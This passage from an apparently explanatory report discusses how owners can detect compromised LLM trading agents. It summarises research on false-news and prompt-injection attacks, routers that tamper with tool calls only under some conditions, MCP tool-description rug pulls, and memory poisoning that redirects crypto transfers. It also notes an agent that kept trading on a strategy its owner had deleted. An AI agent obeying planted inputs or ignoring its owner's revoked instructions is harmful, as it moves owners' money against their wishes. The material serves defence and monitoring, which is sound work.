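A cumulative sum detects a change in trading, whatever the cause. If prices plunge and an uncompromised agent trades 15 times in one day, the sum in the worked example reaches 11, and the owner gets the same alarm as for the altered prompt.

An approved change of strategy can have almost as large an effect. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), owners in the first fleet could set their agent's activity from 1 to 5. Agents at the lowest setting traded in 2.8 percent of their runs and agents at the highest in 16.8 percent. At 12 to 15 runs an hour, that is roughly 8 to 10 trades a day versus 50 to 60. The owner's setting therefore made a sixfold difference, not far below the eightfold rise that the altered prompt caused in TradeTrap.

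Small edits to a prompt can also change how agents trade. Before the launch, the developers found that agents were panic-selling a token because they had misinterpreted how the market compensated the token's holders. The agents had placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. After the developers rewrote the explanation, the share of capital that agents in the affected test group invested rose from 42.9 to 78.0 percent. A monitor that tracked exposure would have raised a false alarm over this fix.

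A dated record of approved changes helps explain alarms. If an agent's trading jumps an hour after its owner raised the activity setting, the alarm has an obvious explanation, but it deserves attention if nobody approved a change. After an approved change, the old value of μ is useless, and the monitor needs some days of new trading before it can test anything. Calculating the expected rate from the owner's settings instead is unreliable, because Barton and colleagues found that written instructions in the second fleet often overrode the frequency setting, and agents traded far more than the setting implied.

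Agents can also drift without anyone changing them. *Agent Drift* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems in long use, reports that typical pre-deployment tests, which run fewer than 50 steps, catch only 25 percent of the drift that eventually appears. A baseline from a short trial would therefore be too narrow for many uncompromised agents. In the year-long stock-market simulations of *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), agents switched trading styles, and their switches only partly followed the patterns behavioural finance would predict.

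One agent in the second DX fleet opened 31 of 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and it still cited the deleted text three weeks later. The agent had kept an old note and no attacker was involved, but its orders would look like the result of memory poisoning to anyone comparing them with the approved strategy.

If clean agents drift, the owner might let the baseline drift with them, for example by setting μ to the average of the last 20 sessions. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared fixed and moving baselines in a simulation of five agents that learned from one another while some facts around them changed. The fixed baseline repeatedly flagged ordinary learning. The moving baseline avoided most of those alarms, but a lasting change eventually became part of it.

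In the worked example, 17 trades a day would be normal under a moving baseline 20 sessions after someone altered the prompt, and any alarm the owner had missed by then would not return. A moving baseline is also poor at detecting gradual changes. Helm and colleagues show that a cumulative sum has the same weakness if its μ comes from recent data, and they conjecture that no monitor can both allow all legitimate learning and catch every adversary. For a single trading agent, a reasonable compromise is to keep the baseline fixed and rebuild it only after the owner has approved a change or examined an alarm and found it harmless.

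Some indicators react less to the market than others, which makes them better candidates for a fixed baseline. In the second DX fleet, agents could trade with borrowed money, and their median leverage, the size of a position relative to the money behind it, was 5 in both calm and volatile markets. Differences between individual agents explained 60 percent of the variation in leverage. The dollar size of positions, by contrast, grew somewhat when prices were more volatile. Ignoring volatility when setting leverage would be bad risk management, but in a fleet like this, a sudden change in an agent's leverage would suggest that its configuration had changed, since market conditions would be an unlikely cause.

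### Comparing an agent with its peers

A monitor that tracks many agents can separate market events from individual ones more directly. It can set μ to the median number of trades that similar agents made that day, instead of the agent's own past average. If the agent trades 15 times on the day of the plunge and its peers' median is 14, then 15 − 14 − 2 = −1 and the sum stays at zero. If the agent trades 17 times and its peers' median is 2, the sum jumps to 13 as before.

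On the first DX fleet's third day, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. Any one of them, seen alone, might have seemed to be acting on a planted tip. The agents did not communicate, but they all read the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume that the next agent saw. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 occasions over the 21 days when at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes. They suspect that the agents' shared model and prompt structure amplified these waves.

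The monitor should compare each agent with peers that have the same settings, and probably the same model, because an agent on activity setting 5 will always look unusually active next to agents on setting 1.

Even within such a group, it makes more sense to compare how much agents trade than what they buy, because an unusual pick is weak evidence of compromise. All agents in the first fleet used the same model, yet 93 percent of their trades fell in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a token and others were selling it. Individual models are also inconsistent. When Barton and colleagues gave models each recorded situation three times and required them to trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35 percent of the situations and two Qwen models in about 90 to 95 percent.

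Peer comparison can miss manipulation that affects every agent. If a false story reaches them all through the same news feed, they may all sell at once, and the monitor will treat the sale as a market event because no agent stands out. The method also needs data from many accounts, which a broker or an agent provider may have but an owner with one agent does not.

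## What marks does a poisoned input leave?

False reports, such as the fake Emulex press release in 2000, moved markets long before language models began to trade. On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136 billion within three minutes.

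The tweet came from the agency's real account, so checking the sender would have made it look more credible. The quickest way to expose either hoax was to ask another source, such as Emulex, the White House or a second news agency. An agent that trades on news has the same problem, and its owner may be asleep when the false report arrives.

### False facts and injected instructions

*Fake News, Real Crashes* measures how often one false news item changes a trading agent's decision. Wang and Saxena deliberately used a simple agent that makes one call to GPT-4o-mini per decision and has no tools. The model receives recent prices for one of 15 US stocks, technical indicators calculated from those prices, the agent's position and some news. It outputs buy, sell or hold and a number of shares.

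The researchers recorded the agent's decision on clean news, added a fabricated item, and ran the agent again. They counted an attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. False information changed the decision in 62 percent of 3,750 runs, while injected instructions did so in 14 percent of 3,000. Including follow-up tests, the study covers about 10,000 decisions.

Random variation does not explain the result, because the decision never changed in 150 reruns on clean news. Those reruns contained no extra item, though, so they cannot rule out that adding any block of text would sway the agent. A smaller test, with only five runs of each version on one stock, suggests that the content matters. A false claim that had always worked failed every time when the researchers removed either its named source or its urgent wording.

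The gap between 62 and 14 percent is slightly too wide, because a quarter of the instruction attacks tried to misuse tools and this agent had none. Without those attacks, the rate for instructions rises to 16 percent, still only about a quarter of the rate for false information.

Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's purpose. Its system prompt tells it to trade on news, so acting on a false report is part of its task, whereas it would have to abandon that task to follow an injected instruction. A monitor that searches the news for hidden commands would therefore miss false reports, the more effective attack.

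Single false facts were the most effective (79 percent), followed by fake panels of technical indicators (65 percent), items claiming that several sources agreed (62 percent), selective evidence (53 percent) and vague talk of bad or good sentiment (51 percent). Two short false reports about company executives changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run.

These results mostly concern agents that did not yet own the stock. When the agent already held shares, it chose to sell them even when the news was clean, so a sale after a false report did not show that the report caused it. The invented 40-share sale was therefore not part of the main experiment.

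### Can a filter recognise a false report?

Wang and Saxena argue that no filter placed in front of the agent can reliably block false news items if it sees only their text.

The argument treats the filter as a function D that takes a text x and returns 1 to flag it or 0 to let it pass. A false report that a company cannot repay its lenders can have the same form as a true report about a different day or company. Whether a report is true depends on events outside x. If D cannot distinguish the wording of the two reports, it must flag both or pass both. A stricter D catches more false reports but also blocks a comparable share of true ones. The test using urgent wording and no source supports this, because genuine breaking news has those features too.

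The logic holds for texts that are alike, but fake articles may differ from genuine ones on average. CU Boulder (2025) describes a comparison in which 88 percent of genuine financial articles focused on accounting, while fake ones were less likely to contain much verifiable data. A filter could use that difference to help detect a long fake analysis, but it would help much less with a one-line headline, which has no room for accounting detail whether it is genuine or fake.

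The argument also depends on which genuine headlines are counted. Suppose a feed carries 10,000 genuine headlines, and 20 of them report a sudden insolvency or arrest. It also carries 10 false headlines of the same kind. A filter that blocks all 30 has a true-positive rate of 100 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent, but it also blocks every genuine report of a sudden insolvency or arrest, which is the news the owner most wants the agent to act on.

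Wang and Saxena propose comparing defences by how many attacks still succeed at a fixed false-positive rate on real news. The crude filter above would do well on that measure unless the test included many genuine reports of disasters. They did not run a text filter on true and false headlines, so their study does not show how much the two overlap.

A filter that does well on ordinary fakes may also fail against fakes selected to evade detection. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generated false versions of Bitcoin news and kept only those that stayed close to the original and that an automated detector did not recognise. Over 60 trading days in 2023, false items made up 69 percent of what the agent retrieved, and 16 of its 60 decisions changed. Without the selection step, only 11 changed. Part of the effect came from changes to the agent's system prompt that encouraged biases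 such as overconfidence. With the prompt left alone, 14 decisions changed. A competing method raised the share of false items to 73 percent but changed only 9 decisions. The number of false items in a trace is therefore a poor measure of whether they affected the trade.

Sometimes the text alone reveals the attack. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) used lookalike characters and hidden text to alter headlines in ways that people cannot see but a model still reads. According to Wang and Saxena, one day of such headlines cut the annual return of the trading systems tested by up to 17.7 percentage points. A program can search for these alterations, since there is little reason for a genuine headline to mix alphabets within a word or contain hidden text. But the trace has to store the exact characters that the model received, because an owner who rereads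 the headline on a screen will see nothing wrong, and a cleaned-up copy in the log may no longer contain the alterations.

### Evidence outside the text

Wang and Saxena limit their argument to filters that read one item in isolation before anyone has verified it. A monitor with the whole decision trace can compare the item with the agent's other inputs and consult outside sources.

Fake indicator panels are the easiest to check this way because the trace also contains the genuine prices, so a program can recalculate the indicators and compare them. Claims about events are harder to check. In the 40-share trace, the headline says the company cannot repay its lenders, yet its last results were steady and its shares still trade at 50 dollars. This mismatch is suspicious, but companies with steady sales do sometimes run out of cash, and if the report is true and new, the price may not have moved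 yet.

A falling price would not prove the headline true either, because other traders may have believed the same false report. In April 2013, a monitor that checked the tweet against the market would have found the S&P 500 dropping, as the tweet implied it should. Price history may still help a little. When Liu and colleagues gave their agent a summary of past market movements, false news changed 11 of the 60 decisions instead of 16. They don't report rerunning the agent on clean inputs, so chance could account for some of that difference.

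Independent sources offer stronger evidence, but ten websites that copied one post count as a single source. Items that merely claimed agreement among several sources changed 62 percent of decisions in the main experiment, so a monitor should count separate origins rather than mentions. To do this, it needs a record of who first published each item and how the item reached the agent's feed.

Confirmation from the company itself is better still. A monitor could look for a matching document in EDGAR, the US regulator's database of company filings, which someone with only a social media account cannot write to. A verified filing proves who made a statement, although the statement could still be false. Early reports of real events often have no matching filing, so an agent that waited for one would also react late to true news. Wang and Saxena recommend both independent sources and company confirmation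 but tested neither.

A monitor that reads traces after the trade has more time than a filter. It can check an hour later whether another agency has confirmed the headline or the company has denied it. By then the agent has sold the 40 shares, but the owner can still buy them back, and can remove the source from the feed before the next run.

### Do better models resist?

Wang and Saxena repeated five of their strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks. The table shows how often each kind of false information changed the models' decisions.

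| Model | False fact | Vague sentiment | Fake indicator panel | Claimed agreement of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

GPT-4o ignored the fake panels, probably because they contradicted the genuine indicators in the same input. It acted on 93 percent of the false facts, which contradicted nothing else in its input.

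GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. It resisted false facts better than GPT-4o but followed the fake panels more often than either of the older models. It never acted on the false facts for two stocks in which it had no position, but they reversed its decision in 33 to 100 percent of runs for three in which it was already invested. Each figure in the table rests on only 15 runs, or 30 for false facts. The researchers also could not lower GPT-5's randomness setting, and their 150 clean reruns used only GPT-4o-mini. Some of GPT-5's changes may therefore have been ordinary variation.

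Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed none of its decisions when the false item came in a block marked as adversarial, but it changed 46 percent of them when the same content appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the news. The item's position changed along with its label, so the label may not explain the whole difference. Still, false news outside a test doesn't come with a warning, and a test that includes one can make a vulnerable model look safe.

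All of these models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to the agents that brokerage customers use today. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024 and GPT-5 from August 2025, and Anthropic has replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with newer versions. Newer models will probably still have difficulty with false facts, because no model can tell from a headline alone whether something happened this morning. But a current agent with a search tool could look for a second source, which the tested agent could not do.

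### Following a story through several agents

Some trading systems divide the work among several models, and the trace then includes the messages between them. Wang and Saxena tested three such designs on eight stocks. Under the same conditions, false information changed 75 percent of a single agent's decisions. It changed 9 percent when three analysts reported to an aggregator, which passed a summary to a trader, and 28 percent when a news analyst, a risk evaluator and a trader worked in sequence. When three analysts debated before the trader decided, it changed 74 percent, because the discussion produced an apparent consensus around the false story.

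The false story appeared in at least one intermediate message in every run of all three designs. In the design with an aggregator, the trader usually saw a hedged summary and did not act on it. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the story appeared would therefore go off in every run, whether the design was resistant or vulnerable, and with the aggregator about nine in ten alarms would be for decisions the story had not changed. The messages are more useful once someone has established that a headline was false, because an investigator can then trace it from one model to the next and see where it was last treated as doubtful.

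A poisoned input may visibly change the forecasts inside a trading system before it changes the trades. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) fed false, negative posts about Apple to a system with a coordinator and separate AI analysts for social media, news and company fundamentals. When 15 percent of the posts that the social media analyst read were false, its forecast was on average 0.78 lower on the study's scale than in a clean run, and the coordinator's was 0.41 lower. The system's risk-adjusted return rose slightly, so an owner monitoring only performance would not have noticed the attack. Designs built to resist manipulation reduced the shift in the final forecast, but the social media analyst's forecast still shifted a lot. An owner could therefore compare that analyst's forecasts with those of the other two and investigate when they diverge, although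 true news that breaks on social media would cause the same divergence. The study covered one stock over one month of 2021 and used GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, both old models.

The trace should also record individual votes. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, false articles made up about a tenth of what a news analyst read, and 19 to 22 percent of the decisions the attacker targeted flipped. The study also tested three GPT-4.1-based analysts who decided by majority vote. False news forced a sale on fewer than 1 percent of days but forced a purchase on 44 percent. On many of those days another analyst already favoured buying, so a single corrupted vote completed the majority. Corrupting a second analyst's inputs raised the rate to 69 percent. A monitor with limited time could start with decisions that one vote settled. The amount of false news is less informative. In the study's main trading pipeline,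 increasing its share from 10 to 80 percent raised the attack's success rate only from 19 to 31 percent.

### Replaying a decision without one input

All of these experiments measure an attack by comparing the attacked run with a clean one. An owner who suspects manipulation has no clean run, because nobody knows which input is false. As a substitute, the owner can replay the recorded decision several times, leaving out a different input each time.

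Let X be the full set of recorded inputs and d(X) the decision the agent made. Let X₋ᵢ be the same set without input i. The decision depends on input i if

d(X₋ᵢ) ≠ d(X).

The order tool must be disconnected during the replay, and the configuration must be the one that was in force at the time. In the invented 40-share case, the results might look like this:

| Input left out | Decision |
|---|---|
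| None | SELL |
| 1, portfolio reader | SELL |
| 2, price feed | SELL |
| 3, company results | SELL |
| 4, the agent's saved note | SELL |
| 5, headline | HOLD |

In the replay, only the headline affects the decision to sell, so the owner should verify the headline first. In its written reasoning, the agent also cites insolvency as the reason for the sale, but the replay tests this directly instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

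The test needs one extra model call per input, five in this case. Wang and Saxena estimate that a GPT-4o-mini call costs about 0.05 cents, so five cost about a quarter of a cent, and that frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much. Long news feeds need more calls. In one of their tests, a false item still changed every decision when it appeared among 240 other headlines, and checking each headline separately would take 241 calls. If a single item is responsible, the owner can find it faster by leaving out half of the headlines at a time. If the decision changes from SELL to HOLD, the item is in the half that was left out; otherwise, it is in the other half. About eight rounds are enough for 241 headlines.

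Randomness can make a harmless input appear to matter. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* repeated its experiments with the models' randomness setting at zero, and attack success rates still differed by an average of 4.2 percentage points between repetitions. If an agent changes its decision by chance in 10 percent of replays, the probability that at least one of the four harmless inputs appears to matter is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. Running the full record and each reduced version ten times would make the pattern much clearer, but it would take 60 calls instead of five.

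Even a clear result shows only that the decision depended on the headline, not that the headline was false. If the company really could not repay its lenders, removing the headline would still turn SELL into HOLD, and the sale would have been what the owner asked for. The replay reduces the number of items to verify from five to one, but someone still has to check that one against an independent source.

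The method can also miss several false items that support one another. If the attacker had planted a second report of the same insolvency, the agent would still see one report when the other was left out, so it would sell every time and the table would show no dependence on any input. Testing every pair would solve this for two items, but the number of pairs grows from 15 for six inputs to 28,920 for 241.

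It takes less computation to group the inputs by what they claim and replay the decision without any report of the insolvency. If the decision then changes to HOLD, it depended on that claim, and the owner can check where each report came from. Two reporters who had each spoken to the lenders would produce the same replay result as two posts by one manipulator, so the owner again needs provenance to tell the cases apart. If the trace records only the text of each item, the owner will have to reconstruct its origin from other sources, and the posts may be gone by then, as happened after the Grok theft.

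## What marks does a hijacked tool or a falsified record leave?

An owner can check a headline against other news sources, but an agent usually learns its own holdings and cash from a single tool. If that tool returns a false balance, the agent may have no other input that contradicts it. To detect this, the owner needs a second record of the balance that the attacker cannot change.

Data on its way to the model can change in four places. A tool can return false results, or its provider can change the description that the model reads to learn what the tool does. A router, a service that relays traffic between the agent and the company that runs the model, can alter messages in either direction. Someone can also falsify the memory that the agent reads in later runs.

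| Where the change happens | Mark | Second record that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | A price or balance that disagrees with another source | Another price feed, the broker's own record |
| Tool description | Text that differs from the approved version | A copy or fingerprint made at approval |
| Router | An order that differs from the one the model produced | The model provider's copy of the output |
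| Memory | An entry that no earlier run wrote, or one about something that never happened | Traces of earlier runs, the broker's list of trades |

### Do the shares and the cash add up?

The cheapest test of a portfolio reader is arithmetic. Leaving aside fees, two sums must hold:

opening shares + purchases − sales = current shares

opening cash − cost of purchases + proceeds of sales = current cash

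In the invented 40-share trace, the account opened with 10,000 dollars and no shares, and the agent's log lists one purchase of 40 shares for 2,000 dollars. Suppose the portfolio reader reports no shares and 8,000 dollars in cash at the next run. The share check fails, because the account should hold 0 + 40 − 0 = 40 shares. The cash check passes, because 10,000 − 2,000 = 8,000. If the reader instead reported 40 shares and 800 dollars, only the cash check would fail, so the owner needs both checks.

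A program can run these sums before every order without calling the model. In TradeTrap, it would have detected the false holding of zero shares in a stock as soon as the agent bought some, because the researchers left a separate record of the agent's positions intact.

An attacker who can also edit the agent's log can make it agree with the false portfolio report. Suppose the attacker adds a second, invented trade to the log, a sale of all 40 shares at 50 dollars, and the portfolio reader reports holdings that match.

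| Record | Shares | Cash in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the agent's log | 0 + 40 − 40 = 0 | 10,000 − 2,000 + 2,000 = 10,000 |
| Portfolio reader | 0 | 10,000 |
| Broker | 40 | 8,000 |

Both internal checks pass, and only the broker's record shows that the sale never happened. If the agent still rates the company a good investment, it may buy another 40 shares. The owner would then hold 80 shares, while the agent's records would show 40.

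The monitor has to get the broker's record through a separate connection, such as a read-only login that the agent does not use. If it used the hijacked portfolio reader, it would get the same false zero.

Investment firms already have to make this comparison. Article 17 of *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, part of a 2017 EU regulation that also appears in UK law, requires them to reconcile their electronic trading logs with information from the venues and brokers that handle their orders. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, explains that post-trade controls are mainly for managing market and credit risk, and that they need reliable information to do so. The rule doesn't cover retail customers with an agent account, but they could run the same check.

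Some mismatches have causes other than manipulation. A two-for-one share split turns 40 shares into 80 without a purchase, and fees, dividends and deposits change the cash balance. An order that the broker has accepted but not yet filled can make the two records differ for a few minutes. The monitor should therefore take splits, fees, dividends and deposits from the broker's list, and compare balances when no orders are open. An agent that hasn't been manipulated can also lose track of its holdings, for example if its program crashes after sending an order but before logging it. When a failed check shows that a record is wrong, the owner still has to find the cause.

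Neither sum can test a market price, so the owner needs a second price feed. Two untampered feeds may differ by a few cents or a few seconds, so the monitor has to tolerate small gaps. A false quote inside that tolerance would go unnoticed, but it could not mislead the agent by much on a single trade. The broker's confirmation can also reveal a false quote, although only after the trade. If the feed showed 20 dollars and the broker filled the order at 50, the owner would know that something was wrong with the quote.

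### The order the model produced and the order the broker received

In the earlier example of a hijacked order tool, the model ordered the sale of 4 shares and the broker received an order for 40. A router can make the same change. Three parties may have recorded the order, and which of their records disagree depends on where the order was changed.

| What changed the order | Provider's copy | Agent's log | Broker's record |
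|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Order tool | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Router | 4 | 40 | 40 |

If the order tool changed an order, a program can detect this by comparing each order in the agent's log with the one the broker received. The program should use the order as received, not as executed, because brokers sometimes fill only part of an order.

A router can alter the order earlier, before it reaches the program around the model. The program then logs an order for 40 shares and sends the same order to the broker, so those two records agree. The log accurately shows what the program received, but the model never produced that order. The model's written reasoning may still mention 4 shares, which would be a useful clue, although the router could have changed that text too.

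Developers use routers because one account gives access to many models, often at a lower price. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a router ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so it holds every prompt, tool result and order in readable form. A request can also pass through several routers in turn. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that clients typically configure only the first and cannot see the rest.

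Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers, including 28 bought from online storefronts and 400 free ones collected from public communities. Nine routers (about 2 percent), one paid and eight free, injected malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials that belonged to the researchers, and one took ether from a wallet after they exposed its private key.

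According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the paper's full text, the researchers ran a coding agent through each router in a closed environment, carried out every tool call it returned, and watched for suspicious network connections and file changes. Two of the nine injecting routers tampered with tool calls only under certain conditions. One behaved normally for its first 50 requests. The other waited until the agent was running without human approval and working on projects in either of two programming languages. An owner who tested either router briefly would probably have found nothing wrong, so there is reason to keep comparing orders after a router passes its first test.

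Other routers may have had conditions that the tests never met, so nine is a minimum for this sample. The 2 percent is a poor guide to how many trading agents face this problem, because the sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and excluded enterprise services, and the tests involved no trades. The mechanism would still work on trading agents, because they place orders through tool calls. The researchers also tested four agent frameworks, including OpenClaw, with their own malicious router, and none checked whether a tool call matched the provider's original.

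Comparing orders does not detect the 17 routers that touched the planted credentials, because copying a key changes nothing in the traffic. If a thief later signs a transfer with a stolen key, the blockchain shows a payment with no matching order, as may have happened in the second Bankr theft. Owners can use the researchers' method of planting a worthless credential in the agent's traffic, where any attempt to use it reveals a leak.

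The agent's owner may have difficulty getting the provider's copy of an order. Xie and colleagues explain that a router usually forwards requests under its own account with the provider. The provider's logs would therefore be available to the router's operator and not to the owner. The owner can instead replay the decision over a direct connection to the provider, with the order tool disconnected. If the model orders the sale of 4 shares in each of ten replays, the order for 40 in the log probably did not come from that model. This is weaker evidence than the original output, because models sometimes vary their decisions.

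Liu and colleagues also tested defences that a client can use alone. According to the blog post, a gate that allowed only approved internet domains and software packages blocked every simulated injection and 1 percent of harmless commands. In another test, attackers who knew about the gate got past it every time. Anomaly screening, which scores each tool call for unusual features, flagged 89 percent of plain injections and about half of evasive ones, with a false-positive rate of 6.7 percent. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it caught only 43.5 percent of plain injections.

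For a financial agent, the equivalent of the gate would be a list of permitted securities and payment addresses. The list would stop a transfer to an unlisted wallet, but it would not stop a router from changing an order for 4 shares of an approved company to 40, because both orders are for a permitted security. At 50 dollars a share, the larger order would be worth 2,000 dollars, so it would also fall under the 2,500-dollar limit in the example.

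The researchers want providers to sign each response, so that the agent's program can verify a tool call before carrying it out. The blog post reports that the researchers knew of no major provider that did this. Xie and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't depend on providers, which is to run the relay inside secure hardware that the router's operator cannot read or alter. The client verifies which code is running there before it sends anything. In their tests, this blocked all four kinds of attack defined by Liu and colleagues, and it added about six milliseconds per request. But the operator has to install it, and operators who alter tool calls are the least likely to do so.

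### When a tool's description changes

An MCP server gives each tool a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it accepts. The model uses the description to decide when to call the tool and how to interpret the result, so a changed description can change decisions even when the tool's figures are accurate. Suppose an account is worth 10,000 dollars, of which 8,000 is available cash. A portfolio reader returns the figure 10,000, and its description defines this as the total value of the account. If someone edits the description to define the figure as available cash, the model will treat all 10,000 dollars as available to spend.

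Security researchers call it a rug pull when a tool is maliciously changed after a user has approved it. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for protecting tool definitions, notes that standard MCP clients typically do not fetch and verify a tool's full definition again after approval. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reports that clients do not alert users when a definition changes. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes a case disclosed by the security company Invariant Labs in which a modified tool appeared to deliver daily trivia while it sent the user's WhatsApp history to someone else.

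A fingerprint exposes changes to a description. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and changing even one character of the text produces a different string. When the owner approves a tool, a program calculates

F₀ = H(server, name, description, inputs)

where H is the hash function. It stores F₀ with the agent's configuration. Before each run, it fetches the current definition, calculates F₁ in the same way, and raises an alarm if F₁ differs from F₀. In the portfolio example, the two fingerprints would differ as soon as "total value" became "available cash".

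The program has to arrange the fields in a fixed order, or a server that lists the same inputs in a different order will cause a false alarm. It should include the server's identity because, as *MCPGuard* explains, a malicious server can register a tool under the same name as a legitimate one. The trace should also keep the full description, because two fingerprints show only that something has changed. Someone has to compare the texts to see whether the change corrected a typo or gave a balance a new meaning.

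MCP-Scan, a tool covered in the survey *MCP-DPT* (2026), already does part of this. It inspects tool descriptions before an agent runs and pins trusted tools to their approved versions. *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends that registries sign descriptions. A signature makes it harder for outsiders to alter a description unnoticed, but it offers less protection against a provider who turns malicious and signs the new version. Comparing the new version with the old fingerprint would still reveal that change.

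A fingerprint cannot show that a tool's description was misleading from the start, and it does not cover the program behind the tool. *MCP-38* includes servers whose code gains a hidden function while the interface stays the same. If a portfolio reader began to return false balances in this way, its fingerprint would still match, and the owner would have to rely on the broker's record to detect the change.

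### False memories in crypto agents

An attacker who falsifies an agent's memory can influence its decisions long after the first contact. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for crypto agents. Bots built with it managed more than $25 million in total at the time. ElizaOS stored conversations from all users and platforms in one database and added parts of that history to the model's input.

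The researchers first sent their own bot a public reply on X asking for a small amount of ether, and the bot paid. They then marked outside text as untrusted and instructed the model not to act on it, which stopped this simple prompt injection but not false memories. The researchers planted a false conversation through the chat service Discord, and when a user later requested a transfer on X, the bot sent the money to the planted address. The bot's replies on Discord had shown no sign of a problem.

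In another experiment, Patlan and colleagues directly edited the database of an agent for the Cosmos blockchain. A user asked for a transfer to one address on a test network, and the agent sent the funds to another. A program that compared the requested recipient with the actual one would have caught this. This check is not possible when an agent decides by itself to make a payment, because there is no request to compare.

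Patlan and colleagues then built CrAIBench, a benchmark of more than 150 blockchain tasks and more than 500 attacks, and tested four models that are now old. Prompt injection almost never worked against Claude Sonnet 3.7, the newest of them. Memory injection still succeeded 55.1 percent of the time against the most advanced model. These tests placed the false memory straight into the model's input, so they do not measure how often an attacker could get it stored and retrieved.

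When the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples of memory injection, the attack success rate fell from 85.1 to 1.7 percent. Warnings in the system prompt stopped only about 30 percent of the attacks. The training result comes from 31 simple tasks with 121 attacks. An owner who rents a commercial model may also be unable to retrain it.

### Finding a poisoned memory

Earlier traces can show whether someone has edited the memory directly. If the saved note in the 40-share trace matches the one in the trace of the run that wrote it, nobody has changed it since. If the note now reads "sell at the first bad news" instead, it has been changed. Some agents also change old notes by summarising or merging them, so each rewrite needs its own entry in the trace.

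The comparison fails if the agent wrote the false note itself after reading a planted article or a false tool result, because the two versions then match. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports that defences have largely neglected false tool results. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) recommends recording the origin of every entry when the agent stores it. An owner who discovers that a price feed was false on one day could then find every note that depended on it.

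Judging an entry by its content is harder, because a poisoned memory can look like an ordinary fact or past experience. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a filter that checks for suspicious phrases, sends doubtful cases to a language model, and stores only entries with a high trust score. *MEMSAD* (2026) checks for statistical anomalies instead. In its tests, combined defences caught every attack with no false alarms.

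Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, got much worse results from anomaly detection. They studied forged notes claiming that the agent had already completed a safety check. When the forgeries used ordinary wording, 85 percent succeeded against GPT-4o despite the detector, and genuine and forged notes had almost the same range of scores. These results do not directly contradict *MEMSAD*, because the attacks differed and Rahman and Kim's detector compared only words. They acknowledge that a stronger detector might do better. Signing each entry hardly helped either, because the forgeries came from a hijacked program that had permission to write to the memory.

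In Rahman and Kim's own defence, code outside the model keeps a separate log of the safety checks the agent has actually carried out. When the agent tries to skip a check, the code ignores the wording of the note and looks for a matching entry in the log. If there is none, the code runs the check. For a financial agent, a forged note might state that a second source had already confirmed a company's insolvency. If the log had no record of that lookup, the code would run it before the agent could sell.

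In 300 trials with reworded forgeries on GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 295 times without a defence and never with the log. The log also never stopped the agent from skipping a check it had really completed. The attack failed with the log largely because the code runs any check that lacks a log entry, regardless of the model's output. This protection covers only checks that the owner has connected to the log. Log entries also need an expiry date, or the agent could skip a solvency check in September because it completed one in March. The work is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

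The same forgeries worked only 44 percent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Rahman and Kim suggest that stronger models are better at interpreting a subtle hint that a check is complete. Patlan and colleagues, however, found that stronger models resisted false memories better. The difference may come from what the memories contained. Many of those in CrAIBench pushed the agent towards a different action from the one the user had requested. A capable model may treat such a memory as suspicious, but a note about a completed check gives it little reason to do so.

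*Hidden in Memory* (2026) examines the model's internal activity instead of its text. Small classifiers trained on as few as 125 documents separated poisoned documents from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.95, meaning that, given one of each, a classifier would score the poisoned one higher more than 95 percent of the time. The method requires access to that internal activity, which owners of agents that run on commercial models usually do not have.

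Another approach starts after the damage. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, replay a harmful decision without each of the memories that the agent retrieved for it, much as an owner can replay a sale without each headline. The influence of memory i is

influence(i) = harm with all memories − harm without memory i

The method combines this score with a second one that measures how strongly a memory contradicts related memories, then removes the memories with the highest combined scores. In tests with GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 70 to 0 percent in question answering and from 83.3 to 0 percent in a task where false memories redirected the agent's actions. Deleting the same number of memories at random left the rates at 74 and 87.3 percent.

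Someone must first notice that a decision was harmful, which is easier with a wrong answer than with a sale that merely turned out badly. Poisoned entries made up 15 to 20 percent of the memory in these tests, and Tan and colleagues report that the method reaches its limits as that share grows. Like the replay of headlines, the method can also miss several false notes that support one another. The second score may not help, because these notes do not contradict one another.

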